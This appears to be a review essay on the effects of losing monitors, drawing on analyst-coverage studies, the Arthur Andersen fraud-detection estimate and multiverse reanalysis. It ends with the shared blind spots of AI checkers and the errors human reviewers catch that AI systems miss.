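Analysts examine what a company reports, and they also publish a forecast that becomes the company's target for the quarter. He and Tian attribute the harm from analyst coverage to the target. An employer can separate the two activities. For example, an insurer could keep people who reopen claims files to look for mistakes without judging its staff on how many files they close each week. That might avoid some of the harm, although nobody has tested it with analysts, who almost always do both.

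Losing an analyst can also reduce investment at a company that has done nothing wrong. Derrien and Kecskés (2013), in *The Real Effects of Financial Shocks*, found that companies that lost an analyst cut investment by 1.9 percent of assets compared with similar companies, and raised less outside money. They argue that investors who know less about a company demand a higher return, which makes some projects too expensive. This is compatible with He and Tian's result, because a company can invest less overall and still get more patents from its research.

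### Losing the last analyst

The closures and mergers mostly took one analyst from companies that had many. Lindsey and Mola studied companies that lost all their analysts between 1983 and 2006. These companies had a median market value of about $25 million, compared with $211 million for companies with coverage, and most had only one analyst the year before they lost coverage. The researchers compared each one with a covered company that had looked similar the previous year, and chose a new match every year.

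In the first year without coverage, the typical company's abnormal accruals were 1.23 percent of assets lower than its match's, meaning that it reported more cautiously. There was no clear difference in the second year, but from the fourth year on the company's abnormal accruals were 1.48 percent of assets higher. Lindsey and Mola suggest that a company may take a year to realise that the analysts have gone, by which time it has settled that year's accounts.

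Anyone who stopped measuring after a year would have wrongly concluded that companies become more honest when fewer analysts watch them. An organisation that reviews a staffing cut after a few months could make the same mistake, particularly if its staff don't yet know that the checks have stopped.

Analysts had mostly chosen to drop these companies, so the comparison depends on how well the matching worked. As a check, Lindsey and Mola found 131 companies whose only analyst had left for reasons unrelated to the company's performance. These companies also shifted from cautious to more flattering accounts, and did so within about a year. They may have reacted faster because by then brokerages had to publish a final report when they ended coverage, so the companies knew at once.

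Another 1,913 companies in the main sample later regained coverage, 63 percent of them with only one analyst in the first year. Companies that regained a single analyst kept inflating their profits much as companies without coverage did, but the inflation faded over the following years at those that regained two or more.

Lindsey and Mola attribute this to competition between analysts. They argue that an analyst gets no reward for exposing aggressive accounting, and that one with no rivals is unlikely to be penalised for an inaccurate forecast. A second analyst makes it riskier to go along with the company. This fits Hong and Kacperczyk's finding that forecasts became more biased when a rival left. Lindsey and Mola also found that companies left with one analyst after a brokerage merger at first managed their earnings less than companies that had only ever had one, but the difference disappeared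 within two or three quarters.

The result suggests that a lone checker whose work nobody else can contradict may achieve very little, but it doesn't establish that every task needs two checkers. A company with two analysts is probably doing better than one with a single analyst, and lenders and journalists may be paying it more attention too. Lindsey and Mola ruled out differences in the analysts' quality and banking ties, but nobody assigned the second analyst at random.

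### Pollution and hidden bad news

Toxic emissions are closer than accruals or share prices to the errors that most organisations worry about, because they are physical events that harm people whatever investors think. In *Analyst Coverage and Corporate Environmental Policies*, Jing, Keasey and colleagues (2024) studied 303 companies that lost analysts through 35 brokerage closures and mergers, and compared them with similar companies that did not. They used the emissions figures that American plants must report to the Environmental Protection Agency.

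Emissions at the affected companies rose by about 13 percent of a standard deviation relative to the others. Enforcement actions against them for environmental violations rose by 7.3 percent. The enforcement figure is valuable because regulators bring these actions, and the brokerage closures didn't reduce their staff. The emissions figure is less reliable because plants report their own emissions. If less closely watched companies also report less honestly, the true increase in emissions was larger.

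Jing and colleagues traced some of the steps in between. Analysts asked fewer questions about the environment when companies presented their earnings. The companies spent less on environmental protection, filed fewer green patents, and were less likely to tie executives' pay to environmental goals. The fall in green patents qualifies He and Tian's work, because a company with fewer analysts may innovate more overall and still neglect innovation that mostly benefits other people.

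Investors also seem to expect less closely watched companies to hide bad news. Kim, Lu and Yu (2019), in *Analyst Coverage and Expected Crash Risk*, found that the risk of a sudden collapse in the share price, as implied by option prices, rose after companies lost analysts to brokerage closures and mergers. Managers who can withhold bad news for longer tend to release more of it at once. Like the value of cash, this risk is a measure of what investors expect, and most of the companies would never have crashed.

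### Where the losses bite

In most of these studies, losing an analyst had a larger effect at companies with few other checks on their managers. The table compares the main results on accounts and cash. The accruals figures come from Irani and Oesch's first paper and the cash figures from Chen and colleagues.

| Outcome | Fewer other checks | More other checks |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal accruals, by number of analysts | +3.0% of assets (average of 12.4 analysts) | +1.1%, not significant (average of 29.7) |
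| Abnormal accruals, by shareholder rights | +4.3% (weak rights) | +1.7%, not significant (strong rights) |
| Abnormal accruals, by who chairs the board | +3.3% (the chief executive) | +1.7%, not significant (someone else) |
| Value of an extra dollar of cash, by number of analysts | −59 cents (about 5 analysts) | −8 cents, not significant (top third) |
| Value of an extra dollar of cash, by competition in the industry | −68 cents (less competition) | −30 cents, not significant (more competition) |

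Shareholder rights count as weak here when a company has many rules that protect its managers from takeovers or being voted out. Competition counts as a check because a company with strong rivals can't afford much waste.

The difference has the same direction in all five rows, but each row is weaker evidence than it looks, because one estimate can be significant and another not without the two being reliably different. For shareholder rights, the estimates of 4.3 and 1.7 differ by 2.6 percentage points. The published results imply a standard error of about 2.3 points for that difference if the two estimates are independent, so chance could easily have produced it. The same rough calculation leads to the same conclusion for the other four rows.

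A further problem is that the 3.0 percent in the first row may be wrong. In the February 2013 draft of the paper, the figures for companies with fewer analysts are identical, to the last decimal, to those for the whole sample in a simpler regression, which looks like a copying mistake. The pattern itself is probably real, because Irani and Oesch's later paper, which used 1,266 affected companies, again found significant changes only at those with below-average coverage.

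The case that losing an analyst matters most where oversight is already weak depends on how often this pattern recurs. Chief executives' pay and the quality of takeovers changed significantly only at companies with few analysts. Emissions rose more where coverage was low, governance was poor or regulators were less strict. Hong and Kacperczyk found by far the largest rise in forecast bias at companies with five analysts or fewer. Many of these results come from the same brokerage mergers, so they overlap, but they concern very different kinds of behaviour.

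Companies with few analysts respond more strongly to losing one, partly because each analyst is a larger share of the group, about 8 percent of 12 compared with about 3 percent of 30. These companies also tend to be smaller, and they may respond more strongly for reasons unrelated to monitoring. The numbers don't transfer to other fields. Twelve analysts counted as thin coverage in one study, while the thinly covered group in another had about five, so neither number is a safe minimum.

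Shareholder rights, auditors and regulators seem to matter, which proportion can't explain. The evidence suggests that one kind of monitor can stand in for another. In their later paper, Irani and Oesch found that companies moved towards accounting tricks only if their auditor was fairly new to them or their past accounts had left room for more. An auditor who had known the company for years apparently kept it in check without the analyst's help. Companies that need outside money may also hold back, since abnormal accruals did not rise significantly at companies whose sales were growing fast.

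If boards and shareholders had relied on analysts to tell them where to look, losing an analyst would have hurt well-governed companies too. Some organisations probably have monitors who depend on others in this way. An insurer, for example, might have an audit team that examines only the claims its reviewers have flagged. It appears to have two layers of checking, but if it dismisses the reviewers, the auditors have nothing to examine. Before relying on another team to replace the reviewers, the insurer should find out whether that team can spot errors without them.

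Which monitor leaves also matters. Chen and colleagues found larger effects on pay and takeovers when the lost analyst had been more critical of the company than most, or had worked for an independent research firm. Both groups were small (only eight of the 46 brokerages were independent), so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Brokerage closures and mergers remove critical and friendly analysts alike, but a manager choosing whom to dismiss may be tempted to start with the people who raise the most objections, and checking could then fall by far more than headcount.

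## How far the broker evidence can be trusted and extended

Researchers have used the same brokerage closures and mergers to study share prices, forecasts, accounts, pay, patents and pollution. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, found 69 papers that use these events, 24 listed in a database and 45 more by following citations. With so many papers on one set of events, some statistically significant results are probably due to chance, and others may depend on how the researchers set up their analysis. Even the sound results mostly describe companies that lost one analyst out of many, which is a much smaller change than replacing a whole checking department.

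### Many outcomes from one set of events

Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 percent of the time. Suppose they test 40 outcomes that losing an analyst does not affect at all. On average,

40 × 0.05 = 2

of them will look significant anyway. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87 percent.

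This matters less when more of the tested effects are real. If the researchers also test 20 outcomes that losing an analyst does affect, and detect effects on 16 of them, then 2 of their 18 significant results are false. If they test only 5 such outcomes and detect effects on 4, then 2 of their 6 significant results are false. Journals publish significant results more readily than insignificant ones, so a reader usually can't tell how many tests found nothing.

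Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Reusing Natural Experiments*, argue that all tests of one event should be treated as a group, even if different people run them years apart, because they all measure effects of the same event. They paired 293 real measures of American companies' accounts and share trading with invented events, so they knew which effects were real. In one simulation, the invented event was a law that states adopted in different years, and it had ten real effects. The usual tests found those ten and about 25 false ones.

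Heath and colleagues' remedy is to demand stronger evidence as the number of earlier findings on the same event grows. The usual cutoff is a t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 1.96. They suggest 2.5 once there are five earlier findings, and 3.0 once there are 20. They derived these cutoffs with the Romano–Wolf method, which limits the chance of even one false finding and allows for outcomes that tend to move together. When they applied the cutoffs to 73 significant results on state laws that made takeovers harder, only 28 remained significant.

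Heath and colleagues did not apply their correction to the brokerage events. If they had, taking the studies in date order, early work such as Kelly and Ljungqvist's on share prices and Hong and Kacperczyk's on forecasts would have faced a lower threshold for significance. The threshold would have been higher for Jing and colleagues' 2024 study of pollution, which would have needed a t-statistic of about 3 or more. One of Hong and Kacperczyk's estimates, the rise in average forecast bias, misses even the ordinary cutoff. A result that fails the higher threshold may still be real, since the corrections missed about a fifth of the real effects in the simulations.

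An organisation that cuts its monitors can easily make the same mistake with its own data. If it tracks 40 measures afterwards and the cut affects none of them, about two will still seem to have changed by chance. It should choose one main measure before the cut, such as the detection rate for seeded errors, and treat unexpected changes in the others as leads to check.

### Events at different times

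The brokerages closed and merged in different years, which can bias the estimates. Researchers often pool such events in a two-way fixed effects regression, which controls for lasting differences between companies and for changes that affect every company in a given year. This regression compares companies that have just lost an analyst with others that may have lost one earlier and may still be changing as a result.

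The table shows how far three companies' bid-ask spreads are above normal, in cents per $1,000 of shares. The figures are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, which lost an analyst at the start of year 1 | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| Company B, which lost an analyst at the start of year 2 | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| Company C, which kept its analysts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing B with C gives the right answer for the first year after a loss, an increase of 2 cents. Comparing B with A gives 2 − 3 = −1, as if losing an analyst had narrowed the spread, although it widened at both companies. If the effect at A had instead faded from 2 cents to 1, this comparison would have given 2 − (−1) = 3 cents, which is too high. Either pattern could occur here. Irani and Oesch found that the effect on accounts shrank over three years, while Lindsey and Mola found an effect that took several years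 to appear.

Gao and Xiao cite several papers on this problem, including *How Much Should We Trust Staggered Difference-in-Differences Estimates?* by Baker, Larcker and Wang (2022). Newer methods avoid it by using as controls only companies that have not yet lost an analyst. One builds a separate comparison for each event and combines them. Another uses unaffected companies to predict what would otherwise have happened to the affected ones. But these methods can give different results. When Gao and Xiao reran one paper on a state law adopted at different dates, the published claim held in 100 percent of the analyses using one of these methods, 81 percent using another and 2 percent using a third.

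The studies by Kelly and Ljungqvist and by Hong and Kacperczyk are less exposed to this bias than a pooled regression would be, because both matched companies separately for each event and followed them for about a year or less. Some bias may remain in Kelly and Ljungqvist's study, because some of its control companies may have lost an analyst a year earlier.

Staggered events can also make results look more certain than they are. In Heath and colleagues' simulations of state laws, the usual tests found an effect in about 8 percent of the outcomes where there was none, rather than the expected 5 percent, probably because they treated each company as a separate case although a law affects all of a state's companies at once. A brokerage closure likewise affects hundreds of companies together. The wild cluster bootstrap accounts for this by repeatedly and randomly flipping the sign of the unexplained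 part of the results for whole groups of companies, to see how large an effect chance could produce. It usually gives wider margins of error.

### Rerunning the studies with AI

Researchers also have to decide which companies to include, how long to follow them, what to adjust for and how to define the outcome. Chen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Irani and Oesch about real activities manipulation, probably in part because the two studies defined it differently. A multiverse analysis reruns a study under many reasonable combinations of such choices and counts how often the conclusion holds.

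Redoing the analyses of a whole field with different analytic choices used to take too much work. Gao and Xiao had AI agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, do this for 324 papers on 13 natural experiments. For each paper, agents rebuilt the data and tried to reproduce the main estimate. They then listed the choices behind the estimate and the options for each choice, with a median of 26 choices and 215 options per paper. Another agent rejected options it judged invalid and combined the rest for the four to eight most important choices, which produced a median of 192 versions of each analysis.

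Gao and Xiao made the agents fix the versions and the significance test before estimating any alternative, to stop them from picking methods that gave a preferred answer. No agent checked its own work or was allowed to read other people's critiques or replications of the paper.

Of the 324 papers, 306 claimed an effect in a particular direction. The agents reproduced the main estimate for 42 percent of those they could test, with the same direction, a p-value of at most 0.10 and a similar size. On average, 68 percent of the different versions had the published direction, but only 25 percent also had a p-value below 0.10. For 23 percent of the claims, no version met both conditions.

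The agreement between versions of a study on the direction of the effect is weaker evidence than it looks. All versions use much the same companies and years, so a chance pattern in the data would appear in many of them.

The sample includes 36 papers on brokerage closures and mergers, which use 56 events between 1984 and 2008. These papers include Kelly and Ljungqvist's study, Hong and Kacperczyk's, both of Irani and Oesch's, Derrien and Kecskés's on investment, and He and Tian's on patents. The sample does not include Chen, Harford and Lin's work on cash, pay and takeovers, or Jing and colleagues' on pollution.

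Gao and Xiao do not identify which of the 36 claims held up. The average share of versions that kept the claim ranged from 14 to 43 percent across the natural experiments they compared, so the brokerage average lies in that range. The natural experiment a paper used explained only about 7 percent of the variation between papers. Some of the brokerage results are therefore likely to be robust and others to depend heavily on the researchers' choices.

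When one claim had twice the published t-statistic of another on the same event, the share of versions in which it held was about 14 percentage points higher. Claims in leading journals held somewhat more often than those in lower-ranked journals, and the direction of a result was slightly more stable when fewer papers had already used the event. These patterns are a reason to put more trust in the early brokerage studies in leading journals, but they are averages and don't establish that any one paper is reliable.

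Claims also seem to hold less often when the outcome is further removed from the event. Those about an event's immediate effect held in 65 percent of versions, compared with 26 percent for outcomes one step removed and 22 percent for more distant ones. The immediate effect of a brokerage closure is that companies have fewer analysts, so every outcome of interest here is at least one step removed. The 65 percent figure comes from only eight papers.

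### What the low success rate means

A low share does not prove a claim false, because a real effect can lose significance in versions that use a noisier measure or a smaller sample. For 28 of the 36 brokerage papers, the agents also used the wild cluster bootstrap, which can make an estimate insignificant without changing its size.

The agents often lacked the original data as well. They found the authors' data or code for only one of the brokerage papers, and they had to use a substitute for at least one data source in 14 of the papers. Across all the events, they reproduced 15 of the 18 claims for which they had such materials, but only 39 percent of the rest. Some of the failures probably come from problems with the rebuilt data rather than with the published studies.

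Better data would not solve the whole problem. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) used a similar method on ten papers from a management journal that had published the authors' materials. The agents reproduced the original estimates in all ten, but in six, fewer than a fifth of the valid versions of the analysis gave an estimate in the published direction with a p-value below 0.05. The sample is small and mostly covers information systems, but it suggests that an estimate can be easy to reproduce and still depend on debatable choices.

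Published robustness checks often miss this because they change one choice at a time. Of the claims the agents reproduced in the larger study, 81 percent held under the original choices with the new significance test. On average, a claim held in 64 percent of the versions that changed one choice and 47 percent of those that changed three or more.

The AI method has its own weaknesses. Gao and Xiao ran each paper only once, with one agent judging which options were valid, and another agent might have judged differently. In the companion study, they gave 150 AI agents the same market data and six questions, and the agents reached different answers. Almost all the disagreement about trends in trading volume arose because some agents counted dollars and others counted shares. The models had also probably seen many of the finance papers in training, so they may have remembered some results.

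The multiverse analysis is a good reason to trust the direction of the brokerage findings more than their size, and to rely more on results that several measures support. An organisation studying its own staffing cuts can use the same approach. If the organisation finds that the estimated effect on detection disappears when it excludes one unusual office or measures for six months instead of three, it should report that.

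### From one analyst to a whole profession

The typical company in Kelly and Ljungqvist's study lost about one analyst in eleven, and only seven companies lost all of them. Most of the outcomes were measured over a year or two. None of these companies replaced the analyst with an AI system. To estimate what happens when nearly all human monitors leave, a reader has to extrapolate well beyond what the studies observed.

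Multiplying the effect of one analyst's departure by the number of analysts would probably underestimate the loss when all of them leave. In the earlier example, where each analyst had a 10 percent chance of being independent enough to publish bad news, losing one of 20 reduces the chance of having at least one such analyst by about 1.35 percentage points. Multiplying by 20 suggests a loss of 27 points, but losing all 20 reduces the chance from 88 percent to zero. Each departure does more harm than the one before because fewer analysts remain who can make up for it. Hong and Kacperczyk's results on forecast bias fit this pattern.

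The profession also survived each closure. Many of Kidder Peabody's analysts moved to other brokerages, and most of the affected companies still had other analysts. Executives therefore had reason to expect scrutiny to continue. If a whole profession disappears, no rivals remain to take over, and eventually few people know how to do the work.

The studies might also overstate the harm. When a company loses an analyst, investors may move their money to similar companies that still have one. A comparison between the two groups then counts the same money twice, as a loss for one and a gain for the other. If every company lost its analysts at once, investors could not make that switch. This double counting matters most for Derrien and Kecskés's results on investment and for the fall in share prices.

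A sudden closure gives nobody time to prepare, whereas an employer who plans a cut can arrange other checks first. The loss of a whole profession might also lead regulators, auditors or new firms to take over work that would be left undone after a single departure. But a replacement may be less independent. *Is there life after loss of analyst coverage?* (Khorana, Mola and Rau, 2009) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report on Friedman's, a jewellery company that lost its only major analyst when ABN Amro closed its US research department. Friedman's then paid another firm $25,000 a year to write about it. That firm did not guarantee good ratings, but it gave 86 percent of the clients it rated a "buy", "strong buy" or similar rating.

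It is hard to say how these reasons balance out for share prices and investment. The argument that the studies understate the harm is stronger for error detection, because an insurer can't escape errors in its own claims files the way investors can move their money to another company.

### Companies that lost every analyst

Khorana and colleagues studied what happened to 2,753 US companies that lost all their analysts between 1983 and 2004, never regained any and stayed on the stock exchange for at least another year. They matched each with a company that still had analysts, had a similar risk of bankruptcy and offered brokerages similar potential revenue.

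Between one and two years after losing coverage, 29 percent of the companies left the exchange, compared with 8 percent of the matched companies. Between two and five years after, the figures were 34 and 18 percent. The companies without analysts also had worse sales and profits, and their shares became harder to trade.

Most of this should not be blamed on the lack of monitors. The analysts had chosen to leave, and Khorana and colleagues conclude that many of them had seen the decline coming. When the researchers further adjusted for bankruptcy risk and brokerage revenue, losing coverage raised the likelihood of leaving the exchange by 26 percent, far less than the raw figures suggest. The sample also leaves out any company that regained an analyst. Companies that recovered were probably more likely to attract analysts again, so excluding them makes losing all coverage look more harmful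 than it was.

A more useful comparison is limited to companies that were performing well when they lost coverage. Analysts had probably dropped these companies because there was little money in following them. Their sales and profits did not worsen relative to their matches, but their market value fell, their shares became harder to trade and institutions held less of their stock. Losing every analyst therefore seems to make investors pay less attention to a healthy company without damaging its business, at least in the years the study covers. The comparison does not measure how many more errors or frauds go unnoticed.

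Lindsey and Mola's study of 131 companies comes closer to a clean test, because each company's only analyst left for unrelated reasons. The companies' accounts became more flattering afterwards. But each company went from one monitor to none, which is different from losing a large group of monitors at once.

### How strong the evidence is

The grades below are for the direction of each effect unless the conclusion mentions a size.

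| Conclusion | Support | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing watched with unwatched companies gives a misleading value for monitors | Well supported | Analysts choose whom to cover, and natural experiments give different answers from ordinary comparisons |
| Investors know less about a company after it loses an analyst for outside reasons | Well supported | Prices, spreads and earnings surprises agree, although the size of the effect is uncertain |
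| The remaining analysts become more optimistic when few rivals are left | Plausible | The effect is large at companies with few analysts, but the average effect is barely significant |
| Managers behave worse when fewer analysts watch them | Plausible | Studies of accounts, pay, takeovers and pollution point the same way, but they reuse the same events and mostly rely on indirect measures |
| Losing every monitor does more harm than adding up single losses would suggest | Plausible | The reasoning is strong, but the only clean cases are small companies that had one analyst |
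| The effect of losing one analyst, multiplied by the number of monitors, gives the effect of losing them all | Unsupported | Each departure does more harm when fewer monitors remain |
| The percentages in these studies apply to claims offices, hospitals or other workplaces | Unsupported | No study measured detection rates, and outsiders there have less reason to replace the lost checking |
| A particular number of monitors is safe | Unsupported | The studies define few and many analysts differently, and none tested a minimum |

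## Turning a loss of monitors into a change in error detection

The broker studies measure what investors know about a company and how the company behaves, but not the share of errors caught. Nobody can convert a 2 percent wider bid-ask spread into a number of missed errors. To decide how many monitors to keep, an organisation needs its own detection rate.

An organisation can't work out its monitors' detection rate just by counting the errors they catch because, as in the insurance office, that count also depends on how many errors there were. It needs a comparison group in which nearly every error is found. The collapse of an audit firm provided such a group for corporate fraud.

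### A detection rate from the fall of Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen audited Enron and about a fifth of large listed American companies. When the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, all of Andersen's clients came under suspicion. They had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look for anything Andersen had missed. Journalists, investors and short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) were looking too. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used this extra scrutiny to estimate how much fraud normally goes unnoticed.

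Suppose the same share of companies was committing fraud among Andersen's clients as elsewhere, and the scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former clients. The share exposed there is then the true share of companies committing fraud. At other companies, the share exposed is the true share multiplied by the normal detection rate. Dividing one by the other removes the unknown amount of fraud:

detection rate = share exposed at other companies ÷ share exposed at former Andersen clients.

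The researchers counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so the scrutiny could expose these frauds but not deter them. The counts for each group below follow from the published totals and ratios.

| Measure of misconduct | 353 former Andersen clients | 2,404 other companies | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud that auditors helped expose | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 29% |
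| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 34% |
| Securities fraud lawsuits | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 47% |
| SEC enforcement actions | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues' best estimate, which combines the top two rows, is 33 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 24 to 45 percent). They prefer those rows because a new auditor is well placed to find bad accounts but much less likely to find, for example, a price-fixing scheme that later leads to a lawsuit.

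Andersen audited Enron, but between 1998 and 2000 its clients did not do significantly worse than other companies on any of eight measures of misconduct, which supports the assumption that they were ordinary companies. The two groups also had similar rates of exposed misconduct from 2004 to 2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded. If the scrutiny had only sped up discoveries that would have happened anyway, the other companies should have had higher rates in those later years.

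The estimate in the top row is based on so few cases that it is sensitive to which ones are included. Andersen had an unusually large number of clients in communications and transport, and leaving that industry out raises the estimate from 29 to 59 percent. The estimate from corrected accounts deserves more weight because the same change only moves it from 34 to 36 percent.

The new scrutiny surely missed some frauds, which makes the estimate too high. If it exposed only three quarters of all frauds, the normal detection rate was about 25 percent rather than 33. Other companies also faced more questions after Enron than before, which raises the estimate further, so Dyck and colleagues treat one third as an upper bound.

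False alarms would instead raise the estimate. A nervous new auditor might insist on correcting accounts that were acceptable. If this explained 10 of the 51 corrections at former Andersen clients and none elsewhere, the estimate in that row would rise from 34 to 42 percent. One third is therefore an upper bound only if the extra cases were genuine. That is uncertain for the fraud cases, which are mostly allegations that companies settled without admitting anything.

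The detection rate can also be used to estimate how common fraud is. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4 percent of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing that share by the detection rate of 0.33 gives an estimate of 10 percent for all fraud, detected or not, with an interval of 7 to 14 percent that reflects only the uncertainty in the detection rate. Using the 47 percent rate for lawsuits instead would give about 7 percent.

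An insurer can use the same method without waiting for a scandal by drawing claims at random and paying an experienced outside team to investigate each one thoroughly. If ordinary checking finds errors in 1.2 percent of claims and the outside team finds them in 2 percent, ordinary checking catches at most 1.2 ÷ 2 = 60 percent of errors, provided the team's findings are correct. Because the claims are drawn at random, the insurer doesn't have to argue that the two groups of claims are alike.

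### The analysts' part in it

The one-third figure covers frauds exposed by anyone. In their earlier study of whistleblowers, Dyck and colleagues credited analysts with 21 of the 152 cases that outsiders exposed. Companies revealed another 64 themselves, so analysts were the first to expose about 10 percent of the known cases. If only a third of frauds come to light, analysts were the first to expose roughly 3 percent of all frauds at large companies.

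If the analysts left, detection might fall by more or less than 3 percentage points. Someone else would eventually have found some of the frauds that analysts exposed, but journalists and regulators also read analysts' reports and might find less without them. The count of 21 also depends on a judgement about whom to credit. It was 24 before the researchers reassigned cases in which unusual short selling came before the exposure.

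Analysts also don't all contribute equally. Of 20 analysts who exposed a fraud, half were on a magazine's list of the best in their industry, compared with about 10 percent of the other analysts covering the same companies. A detection rate measured under one set of rewards also may not hold under another. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare, where a whistleblower can often claim part of the money the government recovers, but only 14 percent in other industries.

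### Monitors who check the same work

The value of keeping a monitor depends on what that person catches and nobody else would. The simplest case has *n* monitors who all examine the same work. Each catches a share *p* of the errors, and whether one monitor misses an error has no bearing on whether another does. An error escapes only if all of them miss it, so

detection rate = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

This is the same arithmetic as for the chance that at least one analyst is willing to publish bad news. With each monitor catching 10 percent of errors, it gives:

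| Monitors | Detection rate | Points lost when one leaves | Points lost when all but one leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41.0% | 6.6 | 31.0 |
| 12 | 71.8% | 3.1 | 61.8 |
| 30 | 95.8% | 0.5 | 85.8 |

This would help explain why losing an analyst had larger effects at companies that few analysts covered. It also means that the effect of a small cut is a poor guide to the effect of a large one. A manager who dismissed one of thirty monitors would see almost no change, and might wrongly conclude that most of the others were unnecessary too.

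Losing one of these monitors, however, increases the number of missed errors by a ninth, whatever the size of the team, because it removes one factor of 0.9 from the share of errors missed. For the team of thirty, missed errors rise from 42 to 47 in every thousand. Whether this increase is tolerable depends on how much harm a missed error does.

False alarms accumulate in the same way. If each monitor independently flags 2 percent of sound cases by mistake, thirty monitors together flag 45 percent of them. Any comparison of team sizes therefore has to include the false-alarm rate, as the sensitivity index does.

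The formula does not apply to a team that divides up its work. In many claims offices, only one monitor reads each claim. Suppose ten monitors each check a tenth of the claims and catch 60 percent of the errors in them. If six leave and the other four keep their usual workload, they read 40 percent of the claims and catch 0.4 × 60 = 24 percent of all errors. Each departure, including the first, lowers detection by 6 percentage points because no one else reads that monitor's claims.

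Errors may also become more common once fewer people are watching, as the studies of company behaviour suggest. Suppose a team of twelve loses one monitor and errors then rise by 10 percent, from 1,000 to 1,100.

| | Twelve monitors | Eleven monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Errors caught | 718 | 755 |
| Errors missed | 282 | 345 |

The remaining monitors catch more errors than the full team did, and could easily take credit for the increase. But missed errors also rise by 22 percent. About half of that rise comes from people making more errors, and half from having one fewer monitor.

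### Shared blind spots

Monitors are seldom independent, because people with the same training who look at the same documents tend to miss the same things. Suppose 30 percent of errors are invisible to everyone on a team, for example because the evidence is in a file that none of them opens. Each monitor still catches 10 percent of all errors, which is one in seven of the visible ones. Thirty such monitors together catch 69 percent of errors, whereas thirty independent monitors would catch 96 percent. Adding more monitors like them could not raise the share above 70 percent.

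A thirty-first monitor of the same kind would add about a tenth of a percentage point. A monitor who did open that file and caught only one in ten of the hidden errors would add 3 points. If both were already on the team, cutting either would reduce the headcount by one, but cutting the second would reduce error detection by about thirty times as much.

AI checkers share blind spots too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI review systems from the first half of 2026. Individual systems caught between 30 and 71 of the errors, and together they caught 93. If their misses had been independent, each error would have had about a 1 in 6,500 chance of escaping all 11 systems, so almost none would have been expected to escape. The seven that did were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that a study had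 reported all its measures.

Combining the systems was still worthwhile, since it raised the catch from 71 to 93. But Litvak did not measure false alarms, which combining systems would also increase. Several of the 11 systems were versions of the same model, and adding more of the same kind might never find the omissions.

For two checkers, the overlap has an exact formula. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply it to pairs of AI models judging the same false claims. If the checkers miss shares *a* and *b* of the errors,

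share both miss = *ab* + *ρ*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. It is zero when the misses are independent and rises as more of them coincide. Two checkers that miss 10 and 5 percent of errors will both miss 0.5 percent if they are independent. If every error that escapes the better checker also escapes the other, they will both miss 5 percent. The number of errors that get through can therefore differ tenfold between pairs with the same individual accuracy.

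Buying the second checker from a different company may not help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked three leading models from different developers to choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. When Gorbett and colleagues paired smaller, older models from different families rather than the same one, the models' errors were less correlated. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent in one version of the test, and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent in another.

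People seem to differ more from AI systems than those systems differ from each other. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of scientific papers. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism in 20.9 percent of the pairs of comments examined, an AI and a human in 5.1 percent, and two humans in 3.4 percent. But these figures measure overlap in what reviewers mentioned, and two reviewers can mention different things while both missing the same serious error.

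### What people catch that an AI misses

Consider an AI that catches 95 percent of errors and a team of people checking the same cases. The team is useful for detection only if it finds some of the remaining 5 percent. The human catch rate on the AI's misses is the share of those errors that the people would catch, and

errors missed by both = errors missed by the AI × (1 − human catch rate on the AI's misses).

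The figures below are illustrations, not measurements from any workplace.

| Human catch rate on the AI's misses | Errors missed with people | Errors missed without them |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 5% |

The AI is equally accurate in both rows, but removing the people more than triples the errors that get through in the top row and raises them by a ninth in the bottom row. In the bottom row, the organisation might do better to spend the money on something else.

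The people could also be equally accurate in both cases. If they catch 70 percent of all errors and their misses are independent of the AI's, they will catch 70 percent of what it misses. By Gorbett and colleagues' formula, a correlation of 0.30 between their misses and the AI's would reduce that to 10 percent. That correlation is close to 0.35, the highest possible with these miss rates. A team's overall detection rate is therefore a poor guide to whether it is still needed. A team that catches only 40 percent of all errors could be more useful than one that catches 70 percent, if it is good at catching the kind that the AI misses.

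People who review only the cases the AI flags can weed out false alarms but will catch none of its misses, however skilled they are. If they also check a random fifth of the cases it passes and catch 70 percent of the errors in that sample, they catch 14 percent of the AI's misses (0.2 × 70 percent). *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on American food aid payments, found that the results depended less on the AI's detection rate when staff also reviewed cases it had not flagged.

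### Evidence from breast cancer screening

Breast cancer screening offers one of the few large datasets for calculating this catch rate, because a cancer that everyone misses often causes symptoms later. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ran an AI system on just over a million past Norwegian scans. Two radiologists had already read each scan without it. The researchers then asked which cancers were on scans that no radiologist would have read if the AI had cleared those it rated least suspicious.

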